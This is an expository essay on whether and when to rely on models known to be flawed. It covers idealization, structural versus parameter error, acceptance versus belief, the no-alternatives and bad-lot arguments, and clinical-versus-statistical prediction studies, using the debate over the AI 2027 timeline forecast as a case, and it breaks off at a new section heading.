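# Using models known to be flawed, and deciding when to drop them

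## What does it mean to use a model known to be wrong?

A model is a simplified description of a real system, often a mathematical one, that people use to draw conclusions about the system. Weather forecasts, epidemic projections and estimates of how soon AI will be able to do a given job all come from models. The people who build these models usually know that they are wrong somewhere, and often know where. They use them anyway, mostly because they have nothing better. Philosophers of science, statisticians and decision theorists have all studied whether this is reasonable, but they sometimes use different terms, so some terms need defining first.

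### What a model is, and why it leaves things out

Philosophers call the part of the world that a model represents its target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the real car's shape but not its material. Even when a model closely resembles its target, it can be hard to convert results from one to the other. An engineer who measures the water resistance of a 1:100 model ship cannot multiply by a hundred to get the real ship's resistance, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way.

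The British statistician George Box (1979) pointed out in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* that any rule of thumb implies an unstated model. In the 1950s, businesses forecast their sales by exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent figures more weight. They had no theory behind it, but statisticians later worked out which kind of random process would make it the best possible method. In effect, the forecasters had been assuming that sales followed such a process.

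A modeller cannot avoid error by putting everything in, as Box showed in a footnote. The modeller might start with a simple formula plus random error, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve. But extreme errors might be more common than the bell curve allows, so the modeller adds a parameter for that. The errors might also be lopsided, which takes another parameter. Each error might depend on the one before it, or on the one before that. Someone could also doubt the formula itself, or the choice of inputs. The list of possible additions never ends, and every added parameter must be estimated from the same data.

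Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that physicists, too, never have a full representation of anything to compare a model with, only other models, and theories that they expect to break down outside some range. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, grants that a true model would be better than a false one but adds that this is "never a choice that we are given". He also reports a referee's complaint that people who praise an experimenter for isolating a system from outside influences will criticise a modeller for doing the same thing on paper.

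### Box's remark

The best-known statement of this idea is George Box's, "All models are wrong but some are useful." People often cite the wrong source for it. Rick Wicklin traced the wording in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a post on the blog of the statistical software company SAS. Box's 1976 article "Science and Statistics" contains the first half of the sentence twice, but only the gist of the second half. The whole sentence first appeared as a section heading in a 1979 paper, which Box had read at a US Army workshop in April 1978. A 1987 textbook he wrote with Norman Draper made it famous.

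Under that heading Box discussed the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often close enough, and physicists can learn from its form because it follows from a picture of how gas molecules behave. Box thought it pointless to ask whether such a law is true. If truth means the whole truth, the answer is no. He wanted people to ask instead, "Is the model illuminating and useful?"

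The 1976 article also gives advice that people quote much less. Since every model is wrong, the scientist must be "alert to what is importantly wrong", and should not worry about mice when there are tigers about. This advice is more demanding than the slogan, which excuses the modeller for being wrong. It requires the modeller to find out which errors could do damage.

Other statisticians have disliked the slogan. David Cox, quoted alongside Box in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021), found it unhelpful just to say that all models are wrong, because the word "model" already implies simplification. Mark van der Laan dismissed the remark as "complete nonsense", according to a 2015 letter in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. Thad Tarpey reversed the slogan in a 2009 talk, whose abstract Gelman (2012)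 reprinted in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*. Tarpey argued that a model is an approximation, which can be poor or misleading, and that calling it "wrong" misdescribes its purpose. Cox and Tarpey seem to have a point, because a criticism that applies equally to every model cannot help anyone choose between two of them or decide whether to trust one. To help with those decisions, "wrong" has to mean something narrower.

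### Three things that "flawed" can mean

Suppose a woman has to drive 60 kilometres to an airport. She divides the distance by an average speed of 80 kilometres an hour and gets 45 minutes. This calculation is a model, and it can be wrong in three different ways.

The first is deliberate simplification. Her formula treats the car as if it moved at one steady speed from her door to the terminal, though she knows it will stop at lights and speed up on the motorway. This does no harm when she calculates her arrival time, because distance divided by the true average speed gives the right answer however the car's speed varied. But the same formula could be badly off if she used it to work out where she would be after five minutes. The same falsehood can be harmless for one question and serious for another, which is why philosophers speak of a model's adequacy for a purpose.

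Philosophers usually call this idealization. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines it as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories, and reports little agreement on what justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes stripping away features that seem irrelevant, such as the colour of the car, from outright distortion, which means assuming something false, such as the car's steady speed.

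On Luo and Chua's account, a distortion is acceptable if someone can check how it affects the answer. Their main example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr assumed that the nucleus stays still, that the electron follows a definite orbit without giving off radiation, and that it moves slowly enough for Newton's mechanics. Physicists knew even then that these assumptions were not strictly accurate. The model still predicted a value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, close to the one experimenters had already measured. A few years later Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version refined the energy levels, accounted for a fine splitting in hydrogen's spectrum, and gave the same results as Bohr's for a slow electron. This showed that Bohr's result did not come from neglecting relativity. Other distortions could not yet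 be corrected, because nobody had a theory of what was inside a proton.

This kind of checking is incomplete, and some philosophers doubt that scientists do much of it. Potochnik, to whom Luo and Chua are responding, holds that researchers put little effort into removing idealizations or controlling their influence. Simplification can also fail, as it did with Einstein's static universe.

The second kind of flaw is parameter error, in which the model has the right form but contains a wrong number. If roadworks have slowed the airport road at all hours and the true average is 60 kilometres an hour, the drive takes an hour and the woman arrives 15 minutes late. Correcting the average speed is enough to make the formula work again.

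Structural error is worse, because the formula is missing a factor or has the wrong shape, and no choice of numbers can repair it. Suppose the road is clear at eleven in the morning, when the car averages 80 kilometres an hour, and jammed at eight, when it averages 40. The two trips take 45 and 90 minutes, but the formula has no place for the time of day. If she tunes the speed to fit both trips as well as possible, she gets about 53 kilometres an hour and a predicted time of 67.5 minutes, which is 22.5 minutes too long for the eleven o'clock trip and too short by the same amount for the eight o'clock one. The car does not average 53 on either trip, so the tuned speed no longer describes the road and only compensates for the error in the formula.

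*A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) treats structural error in large simulations of the planet as the mismatch that remains when no parameter values can reproduce the observations, even after allowing for uncertainty. If modellers tune the simulation to those observations anyway, the parameters shift to compensate for a fault they did not cause. The paper's method leaves such observations out of the tuning. Wimsatt gave a similar warning about evolutionary biology. A simple model that fits the data may only hide the need for a more complex one unless somebody checks that the fitted values occur in nature, which he said people seldom do.

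A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the form is right. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, built a clean demonstration with cells growing in a dish. They used the equation

du/dt = r · u · (1 − (u/K)^β)

where u is the density of cells, r is their growth rate when they have plenty of room, K is the highest density that the dish can support, and β sets how crowding slows growth as the dish fills. They generated artificial data with β = 2 and the same r throughout, varying only how many cells the dish started with. Then they fitted the standard textbook curve, which fixes β at 1. The fits were excellent, and each data set gave a precise estimate of r. But the estimates depended strongly on the starting density. A biologist comparing two such experiments would have concluded that the cells differed, when they were identical.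 Because the data were artificial, the true r was known from the start. With real cells the biologist would have had only the good fit to go on.

In practice the kinds of error are hard to pull apart. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, writes the total error of a computer simulation roughly as a sum:

total error ≈ structural error + parameter error + numerical error

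The last term covers the approximations that a computer makes in solving the equations. Smyl warns that the split is not unique, and that data can often determine only some combination of the terms. In the airport example, if the woman has made the trip once, at eight in the morning, she knows only that it took 90 minutes. She cannot tell from one trip whether she had the speed wrong or the formula needs to account for the time of day. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that leaving structural error out of the analysis can make estimates both biased and overconfident. When they added a term for it, their predictions were accurate within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter values only by also supplying realistic assumptions about the structural error.

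Statisticians call a family of models misspecified when it does not contain the true process. The driver's family is the formula with every possible speed in it. With roadworks, she has picked the wrong speed, but the family contains the right one. In rush hour, no single speed makes the formula correct, so the family is misspecified. Much of decision theory since Abraham Wald's work in 1950 has assumed that the correct model is among those the decision maker considers. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues drop that assumption, and compare the correct model to the phoenix in an old Italian libretto, which everyone says exists though nobody knows where.

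A model is flawed, rather than merely imperfect, if its users know it is wrong in ways that could change its conclusions. A wrong number or a structural error counts if it changes the answer enough to matter, but a simplification that doesn't affect the answer does not.

### Believing a model and using it

People can use a model without believing it, so knowing that a model is false does not settle what to do with it. The driver has at least three options. She can believe that the trip takes 45 minutes. She can doubt it but still act as if it were true, leaving exactly 45 minutes before she has to be there. Or she can treat the 45 minutes as one input, along with a traffic report and her memory of the last trip, and leave earlier.

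Philosophers call the middle option acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one setting and not in another, whatever one believes. The driver might plan on 45 minutes to meet a friend for coffee but refuse to plan on it for a flight. Her evidence is the same both times, and only the consequences of being late differ. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief slightly differently, holding that belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, while acceptance is a choice and is all or nothing. In his account, accepting a claim, unlike believing it, also commits a person to whatever follows from it. Accepting a flawed model is therefore risky, because the user commits to its faulty conclusions along with its sound ones. A driver who treats the model as one input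 accepts only that the formula gives 45 minutes, which is true, and then decides how much weight to give that estimate.

Bas van Fraassen held that a scientist can accept a theory while believing only its claims about observable things. Dellsén, in *Reconstructed Empiricism*, notes that a number of philosophers deny that acceptance and belief can be told apart at all. But if acceptance were just belief, it would be hard to explain how anyone sensible uses the ideal gas law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related puzzle for anyone who measures belief by probability, which is how a person can give any positive probability to a plainly idealized model.

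A forecaster may write on the first page that the model is wrong, and then hand over its central estimate for others to plan around. Even though the forecaster has admitted the model is wrong, the planners are still using it as if it were true unless the admission changes something they do, such as the margin they leave.

### A known fault and a decision that cannot wait

The problem, then, is this. A model has known faults, and they are large enough to change its answer. A decision is due, and it will probably go ahead on some basis or other whether or not anyone repairs the model in time. Nobody has a better model, so this one is the least-bad model: the best of those now available, however poor that is. AI forecasters were in roughly this position with the AI 2027 timeline model, a 2025 forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. Its users can respond in four ways:

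- Keep it. They go on using the model for the same purposes as before, perhaps with a warning attached or a wider range around its answer.
- Restrict its use. The driver could trust her formula at eleven in the morning and ignore it at eight. Wimsatt lists "very local applicability" as the first of seven ways in which a model can be false, and remarks that it is a fault only if someone applies the model more broadly.
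- Replace it. By assumption nothing better is to hand, so this means building something new, or moving to a model with different faults and finding out whether those matter less.
- Withdraw it. They stop using the model and tell the people who relied on it. The decision is still due, and somebody has to make it by judgement or get it postponed.

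## Does the lack of a better model justify using a flawed one?

The usual defence of a flawed model, that nobody has a better one, is an argument from necessity. Written out in full, it starts from three premises:

1. Somebody has to choose now, before a better model can exist.
2. Doing nothing is also a choice.
3. Anyone who refuses to use a model relies on an unstated one instead.

So the least-bad model should guide the choice.

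The conclusion does not follow from these three premises, because all three could be true while the unstated model was the better guide, or while every model was so poor that people would do better to plan without a forecast. People who use this argument rarely state the fourth premise it needs, which is that the least-bad model is a better guide than whatever they would use in its place.

Nearly every step of this argument came up in June 2025, after *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) attacked the AI 2027 timeline model and objected to people "basing life decisions" on it. Titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist.

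### Doing nothing is a bet too

Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, accepted the technical criticisms but defended the people who had acted on the forecast. Ma argued that someone who declines to act on a bad model still acts on another, often a rule of thumb such as staying in one's present job. The life decisions Ma could find were mostly moves into AI safety work, changes in saving, and delays in having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. Ma thought these were fair hedges that would do no lasting damage if powerful AI came late. That seems right about saving, but a delay of a few years can leave some people unable to have children.

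titotal had advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI. Ma doubted that such plans exist in AI governance. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might go straight into state politics or ally with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building up expertise. A compromise between the two could do badly in both cases. Waiting for a better forecast has a cost as well, because good models take time to build and check, and if AI is coming soon they will arrive too late to help.

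Ma also pointed out that the two possible mistakes may not cost the same. Suppose that acting early gains G if powerful AI comes soon and wastes C if it comes late, and let p be the probability that it comes soon. Acting early is worthwhile when

p · G > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + G)

If G is nine times C, any probability above 10 per cent is enough. Ma gave no such numbers, and allowed that in governance overreacting might be the worse mistake. But the formula shows that the decision may depend little on the model. Someone who already puts the chance at 40 per cent for other reasons can decide without AI 2027, while someone near 10 per cent needs it to be accurate.

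In the comments under the critique, Anthony DiGiovanni questioned whether people should put a single number on p. If the evidence supports only a range, say 3 to 30 per cent, then acting early is better at one end of the range and worse at the other. On DiGiovanni's view, both choices are then permissible, and doing nothing has no special status. Ryan Greenblatt replied that in practice people do better by acting on their best estimate, and that a range wide enough to include every plausible belief would run from almost 0 to almost 1. So people who agree that inaction is a choice can still disagree about whether a weak model gives them any reason to prefer one option.

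The claim that everyone uses some model (premise 3) is older than this dispute. In *Why Model?*, Joshua Epstein (2008), who builds computer simulations of societies, tells people who ask why anyone should model, "You are a modeler." Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is running a model with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. When such people ask whether he can validate his model, he asks the same about theirs. He can at least write his down, so that others can repeat it, compare it with past cases and vary its inputs.

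This is a good argument for writing models down, but it does not show that anyone should follow the best one. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, such as deciding what data to collect. He notes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let us predict when the next one will come. He adds that models do not remove the need for judgement in policy.

JWS, another pseudonymous commenter, disputed premise 3 directly. Ben West had asked under titotal's post what model people should use instead, and JWS replied that it was clearly false that people must base life decisions on a toy model, unless "model" just means any reason or justification. West answered that he did mean it in that broad sense. In his view, going on intuition is one more model, with no special standing, and a person could compare it with AI 2027 and find it better.

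Once West says this, the argument from necessity becomes much weaker. If any hunch counts as a model, premise 3 is true, but then hunches are also candidates for the least-bad model, and we have no reason so far to prefer AI 2027 to them. If only equations and code count, premise 3 is false, because people often make decisions without either.

### "Least bad" and the demand for an alternative

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied on the same page for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. He granted that the model was imperfect but thought it the "least bad" existing timeline model, and he challenged others to do better. He would have liked more checks against data, but did not think them feasible for a model that included every important factor. His main reasons for publishing it anyway were that readers could see where the estimates in AI 2027 came from and criticise them,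 and that other forecasters could build on the work.

Both reasons are sound, and the critique is evidence for the first. The authors had published their code, which let titotal find the faults, and they paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes. But these are reasons to publish a flawed model, and a reader could accept both without changing any plans. Lifland went further, saying that the model featured more prominently than any other in his own views on timelines.

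titotal had written that a model should have strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. West challenged this standard by asking whether any AI timeline model met it and, if none did, how people were supposed to decide. The question was fair, because a standard that no model meets can't help people choose between models. West guessed that titotal might prefer to extend the trend measured by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete.

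titotal declined to offer an alternative. Any attempt would also be shaky, the critique explained, and turning vague beliefs into exact yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. Readers should instead look for robust plans and avoid actions that could "blow up in your face" if they turned out to be badly wrong.

A critic can point out a model's flaws without having a better model. A passenger can say that the driver's formula ignores rush hour, and the driver can respond by leaving an hour earlier, even if neither has a better formula. Titotal accepts that people must choose but denies premise 4, that the least-bad model is a better guide than planning without one. But a robust plan also depends on estimates. A driver who leaves an hour early assumes that the jam will not last two hours. Lifland similarly agreed with most of titotal's advice but thought it hard to follow without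 at least a vague idea of how likely the various outcomes were. He noted that titotal had not said how likely human-level AI was by 2030.

Gregory Lewis thought West had missed titotal's claim. As Lewis read it, the critique tried to show that the forecasters' work should not persuade anyone who did not already believe them, rather than that 2027 was a little less likely than they thought. Someone who insists on using models could build many different ones, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027 very little weight among them. This is another objection to premise 4, because even the best single model need not be the one to follow.

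JWS denied that a shoddy model is always better than none, and gave two examples. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The other was the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which politicians used to justify austerity in Europe in the 2010s. Its argument became much less convincing after critics corrected a spreadsheet error, which by JWS's account had left only fifteen of about twenty countries in an average.

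These examples prove less than JWS wanted. JWS chose them because they had failed, so they cannot show how often models do worse than no model. More importantly, they involve people who trusted a model whose faults they had not noticed or admitted. Someone who knows a model's faults could use it more carefully. But the examples do refute the claim that a model is always better than no model, and the argument from necessity seems to need something close to that claim, because it recommends using the best available model without examining it.

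JWS also repeated another commenter's remark that people shouldn't grade models on a curve. A teacher who grades on a curve gives the best paper the top mark, even if every student has failed to learn the subject. Thompson and Smith (2019) make the same point about weather, climate and economic forecasting in *Escape from model-land*. They want modellers to show that a model is adequate for its purpose, "not merely today's best available", and they call it nonsense to use a misleading forecast just because no better one exists.

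### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar inference in science, called "inference to the best explanation", in which a scientist believes whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. In *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the one they choose "may well be the best of a bad lot".

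His reasoning is short. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than false. Comparing it with its rivals can show that it beats them, but it can be true only if the truth is somewhere in the set. So its probability cannot be higher than the probability that the set contains the truth:

P(the best hypothesis is true) ≤ P(the set contains the true one)

If a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that one of their five models is right, the best of the five can be at most 30 per cent likely to be right, however easily it beats the other four.

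Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, replies that the objection, if it worked, would count against every form of inference, and that inference to the best explanation was never meant to do what the objection requires of it. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, separates replies like this from those that concede the problem and reformulate the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, reformulates the rule so that people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry.

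None of this helps much when users already know that their model is flawed, and so is not the true one. They can still hope for a model that is close enough to the truth for the decision they face, but the objection applies to that hope too, because even the best candidate may not be close enough.

Work on AI timelines also seems to be at too early a stage to meet Davey's condition. titotal drew six curves through the same data on AI progress, each with a plausible story about which data points to ignore, and endorsed none of them. Depending on the curve, AI that outperforms human programmers arrives in less than a year, in ten years or never. A forecaster in that position has not surveyed the available explanations well enough to judge how strongly beating the others supports any one of them.

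### When failing to find a rival counts as evidence

Sometimes, though, the lack of a rival is real evidence. Physicists cannot yet test string theory directly, but some trust it partly because they have searched hard for an alternative and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, work out when this is reasonable. They use three quantities:

- T: the theory agrees with all observations, past and future.
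- F: scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative and have not found one.
- Y: the number of acceptable alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to fail to find one. They are also more likely to have hit on a good theory in the first place, because there were fewer wrong ones to hit on. So F is evidence that Y is small, and a small Y is evidence for T. Dawid and colleagues prove that P(T | F) > P(T), given five conditions:

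- For anyone who knew how many alternatives exist, the failed search would be no further evidence about the theory.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is.
- Extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
- Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
- There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller one makes both a failed search and a correct theory strictly more likely.

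The proof still works if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) extends it to cases where the number of alternatives depends on the problem's difficulty.

The theorem guarantees that a failed search for alternatives gives a theory some support, but the support may be tiny. Suppose there are either no alternatives or many, with equal probability, and that the theory has an 80 per cent chance of being right in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Its chance before any search is then 50 per cent. A failed search raises this to 60 per cent if the search had a 50 per cent chance of finding an alternative when many exist, but only to about 51 per cent if it had a 5 per cent chance. "Nobody has come up with anything better" is therefore weak evidence unless many capable people have tried.

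Even then, the search may have failed because the problem is too hard. Dawid and colleagues admit that a failed search also supports this explanation, perhaps more than it supports the theory. Tushar Menon argued that their proof matters only for someone who starts with implausibly tuned probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof cannot persuade an empiricist who did not already accept this kind of evidence.

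Dawid's reply applies poorly to AI timelines. Researchers in a field can point to earlier theories that passed their tests, but nobody has yet forecast the arrival of human-level AI and then checked the answer. It is also doubtful that the search for a better model has failed. Forecasters have alternatives to AI 2027, including METR's plain extrapolation and titotal's curves, though they disagree about which is least bad.

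The theorem also gives no support to a model if people are certain that it is wrong about some past or future observation. T then has probability zero for them, however many alternatives there are, so a smaller Y cannot make T more likely and the fifth condition fails. A defender could replace T with a weaker claim, such as "this model is accurate enough to plan next year's budget". The argument might then work, but only if people had searched seriously for other models that were accurate enough for the budget.

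The lack of an alternative probably works best as support for general claims. According to Dawid and colleagues, particle physicists from the 1980s on saw no alternative to some form of the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of particles. They confidently expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of it, but they put no particular trust in any of the detailed versions. Similarly, a long failure to explain AI's recent progress without assuming rapid improvement could support the general claim that AI is improving rapidly, but it would be much weaker support for one particular curve.

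### Acting on the best model without believing it

Defenders of a flawed model can concede all this and say that they only want to use it. Van Fraassen allows for that in his answer to the argument that scientists must choose among the theories they have. He says that circumstances can force people to act on the best available option, but not to believe that it is a good one. He borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains has to jump a crevasse or stay out all night. A fall would almost certainly kill her, and so would the cold. If she jumps, nobody can infer that she expected to make it, because even a very low chance would be worth taking.

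In van Fraassen's second example, a princess must open one of N doors, with tigers behind all but one. Her choice of door shows only that she thought it had at least a 1/N chance of being safe. If there might be a tiger behind every door, her choice does not show even that. According to van Fraassen, scientists who stake their careers on a theory are in a similar position, since they can consider the work worthwhile even if it ends by exposing the theory's limits.

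So being the best available can be a reason to use a model without being a reason to believe it. But the walker jumps because staying put is just as deadly. If she had a warm tent, a low chance of getting across would be a good reason to stay. She also chooses between two actions without having to choose between two theories about crevasses. The argument from necessity blurs the difference between choosing an action and choosing a model. A deadline can force someone to act without forcing them to pick a model and do whatever it recommends.

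Thompson and Smith describe a working example, the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. The charities cannot put the decision off, and people could die if they do nothing, so premises 1 and 2 hold. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are good enough to act on several days ahead. Thompson and Smith expect that forecasts of some other hazards, such as cyclones and droughts, will sometimes contain almost no useful information. In those cases, they would advise the charities to ignore the forecast and decide on social, economic and practical grounds.

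A bad enough forecast can also be worse than none. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine an apprentice who forecasts the fish in a pond. He writes r for the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and uses this formula to get from one week to the next:

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true formula is slightly different:

next r = 0.9 · 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³)

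Over a single week the two formulas never disagree by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 possible starting values, all consistent with one true starting point, and ran them forward under both formulas. They divided the range of r into 32 bins and counted the values in each to get a probability forecast from each formula. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but after eight they had almost nothing in common. The apprentice's forecast gave a very low probability to what actually happened and high probabilities to things that did not, which made it "worse than useless". Somebody who knew nothing about fish and gave each bin an equal chance, about 3 per cent, would have done better.

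The apprentice had no better formula, and his would have passed any ordinary check against the following week's fish count, but it still predicted the eighth week badly. The example shows that a model may not be worth using even if no better one is available. It does not show that AI 2027 was worse than useless, because the pond is a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow quickly, and a forecast that extends a smooth curve may not fail in this way.

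Arepo, a commenter on the AI 2027 critique, found it reasonable for the forecasters to claim only that people should not dismiss the possibility of superhuman AI by 2027, and West agreed that this was their claim. Arepo found it much harder to defend using the model to move AI safety researchers towards shorter timelines or to redirect a large share of charitable money, and worried that the forecast could be used to justify policies that worsen relations between the United States and China. A rough model may be enough reason to take a possibility seriously, but people need some evidence that it predicts better than the judgement they would otherwise use before they reorganise their work around its dates.

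## Do flawed models do better than judgement without a model?

Researchers have studied this question for almost a century, mostly by giving a formula and an expert the same cases and checking which predicts better. The formula usually does at least as well, even when it is crude. But nearly all of the evidence comes from tasks that people repeat many times, and its implications for a single forecast of something new are much less clear.

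### Formulas against experts

In one of the first comparisons, in 1928, a sociologist named Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each person, such as age, type of crime and length of sentence, and counted how many pointed towards success on parole. Prison psychiatrists judged the same cases. Two psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the count. Their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

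The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this study and others like it in a 1954 book, which Pollock quotes at length in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl (1996) say in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie.

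In one of Meehl's studies, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 students by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers, plus more test scores, an eight-page form from each student and an interview. Their predictions had a correlation of .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the clerk's predictions were .45 and .70. The extra information apparently did not help the counsellors.

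Meehl drew cautious conclusions from the studies. Nearly all of them tested predictions of success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from severe mental illness. He knew little about how good the experts were. Some researchers had also tested their formula on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

A later and much broader review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons, and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same studies, called a study decisive if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the experts and 64 were ties. The experts often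 had more information than the formula and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference.

Formulas clearly beat experts in just under half of the studies, a weaker result than people sometimes take from this literature. Grove and Meehl would also count the ties for the formula, because a formula usually costs less. That is a good reason for preferring a parole checklist, but not for preferring a model that takes a team a year to build.

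### Why arbitrary weights can win

A linear model multiplies each clue by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a model "improper" if its weights are chosen any other way, and reports how well such models did in earlier tests by Dawes and his colleague Corrigan. They put all the clues for each task on a common scale, then drew the weights at random, 10,000 times per task. They also tried giving every clue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

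| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

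Random weights did better than the judges on every line. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence, because the people predicting grades were graduate students and the .19 for Oregon's admissions committee comes from only 23 cases. But the first line involved 29 clinical psychologists and 861 patients, and the average psychologist still did slightly worse than random weights.

The weights were less arbitrary than they sound, because only their size was random. Dawes and Corrigan fixed the direction of each clue by common sense, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. Once the directions are right, the sizes matter surprisingly little. Take two unrelated clues, X and Y, on the same scale. One person scores applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, so they disagree completely about which clue matters more. Their scores still have a correlation of

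(1·2 + 2·1) / (1² + 2²) = 4/5 = .80

Adding clues together also cancels some of the noise in each. If there are m clues, each with a correlation of r with the outcome and of s with one another, their plain sum has a correlation with the outcome of

m·r / √(m + m(m − 1)·s)

Four weak clues that each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with each other give a correlation of about .47 when added with equal weights. Fitted weights should do better, but they have to be estimated, and the estimates are poor when there are few cases. Dawes wanted at least 15 or 20 cases per clue. Equal weights predicted better in the grades task, which had nine students per clue, while fitted weights predicted much better in the psychiatric task, which had 78 patients per clue.

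Human judges are also inconsistent. Researchers have built linear models of individual judges by finding the weights that best reproduce each judge's predictions, and these models usually predict better than the judge does. One explanation was that the model keeps the judge's knowledge and removes the inconsistency. Dawes doubted this because random weights did about as well as the judges' own, which suggested that the judges' sense of which clues mattered most added nothing.

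People were still needed to choose the clues, even when they were bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features of each and rated how severe the disease was. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features did once a researcher put them into a formula.

### Many students and one arrival date

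In these tasks, there were dozens or hundreds of similar cases, the outcome was usually known within a few years, and everyone knew which way most of the clues pointed. Thompson and Smith call such tasks "weather-like", because a forecaster can make the same kind of forecast many times and check the results. They call a task "climate-like" if there is only one forecast to make, or if the answer will come long after the model has gone out of use. Their examples include predicting how the euro would respond if Greece left it. Predicting when AI will match the best human programmers is also climate-like.

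Dawes often heard the objection that his results might not hold for important, long-range outcomes. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas should get worse faster than people do. He added that critics had had 25 years to find a counterexample. This reply is fair for outcomes such as students' careers after twenty years, because there are many students to study. It is weaker for a one-off event, because no study could produce a counterexample.

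A timeline model also has to get the date itself right, whereas correlation mostly measures whether a formula puts cases in the right order. Dawes defended correlation by arguing that an admissions committee only needs to find the best applicants. If a formula predicted every grade a full point too high, its correlation would not change and the committee would admit the same people. A timeline model has no cases to rank, and if its date is ten years off, the forecast is wrong.

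Dawes varied the model's weights but kept its form fixed, so his results show that one kind of model tolerates large parameter errors. They provide little evidence about structural error, which is the more serious worry with AI timelines because titotal's six curves differed in shape as well as in their numbers.

An expert who guesses when AI will reach some level also has no record of earlier guesses about the same event to learn from. The counsellors and psychiatrists in Meehl's studies had far more practice at their tasks, and it did not help them much. For one-off forecasts, the clinical studies give a reason to be suspicious of unaided experts, but not much reason to trust the model.

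### Dropping a formula because it makes mistakes

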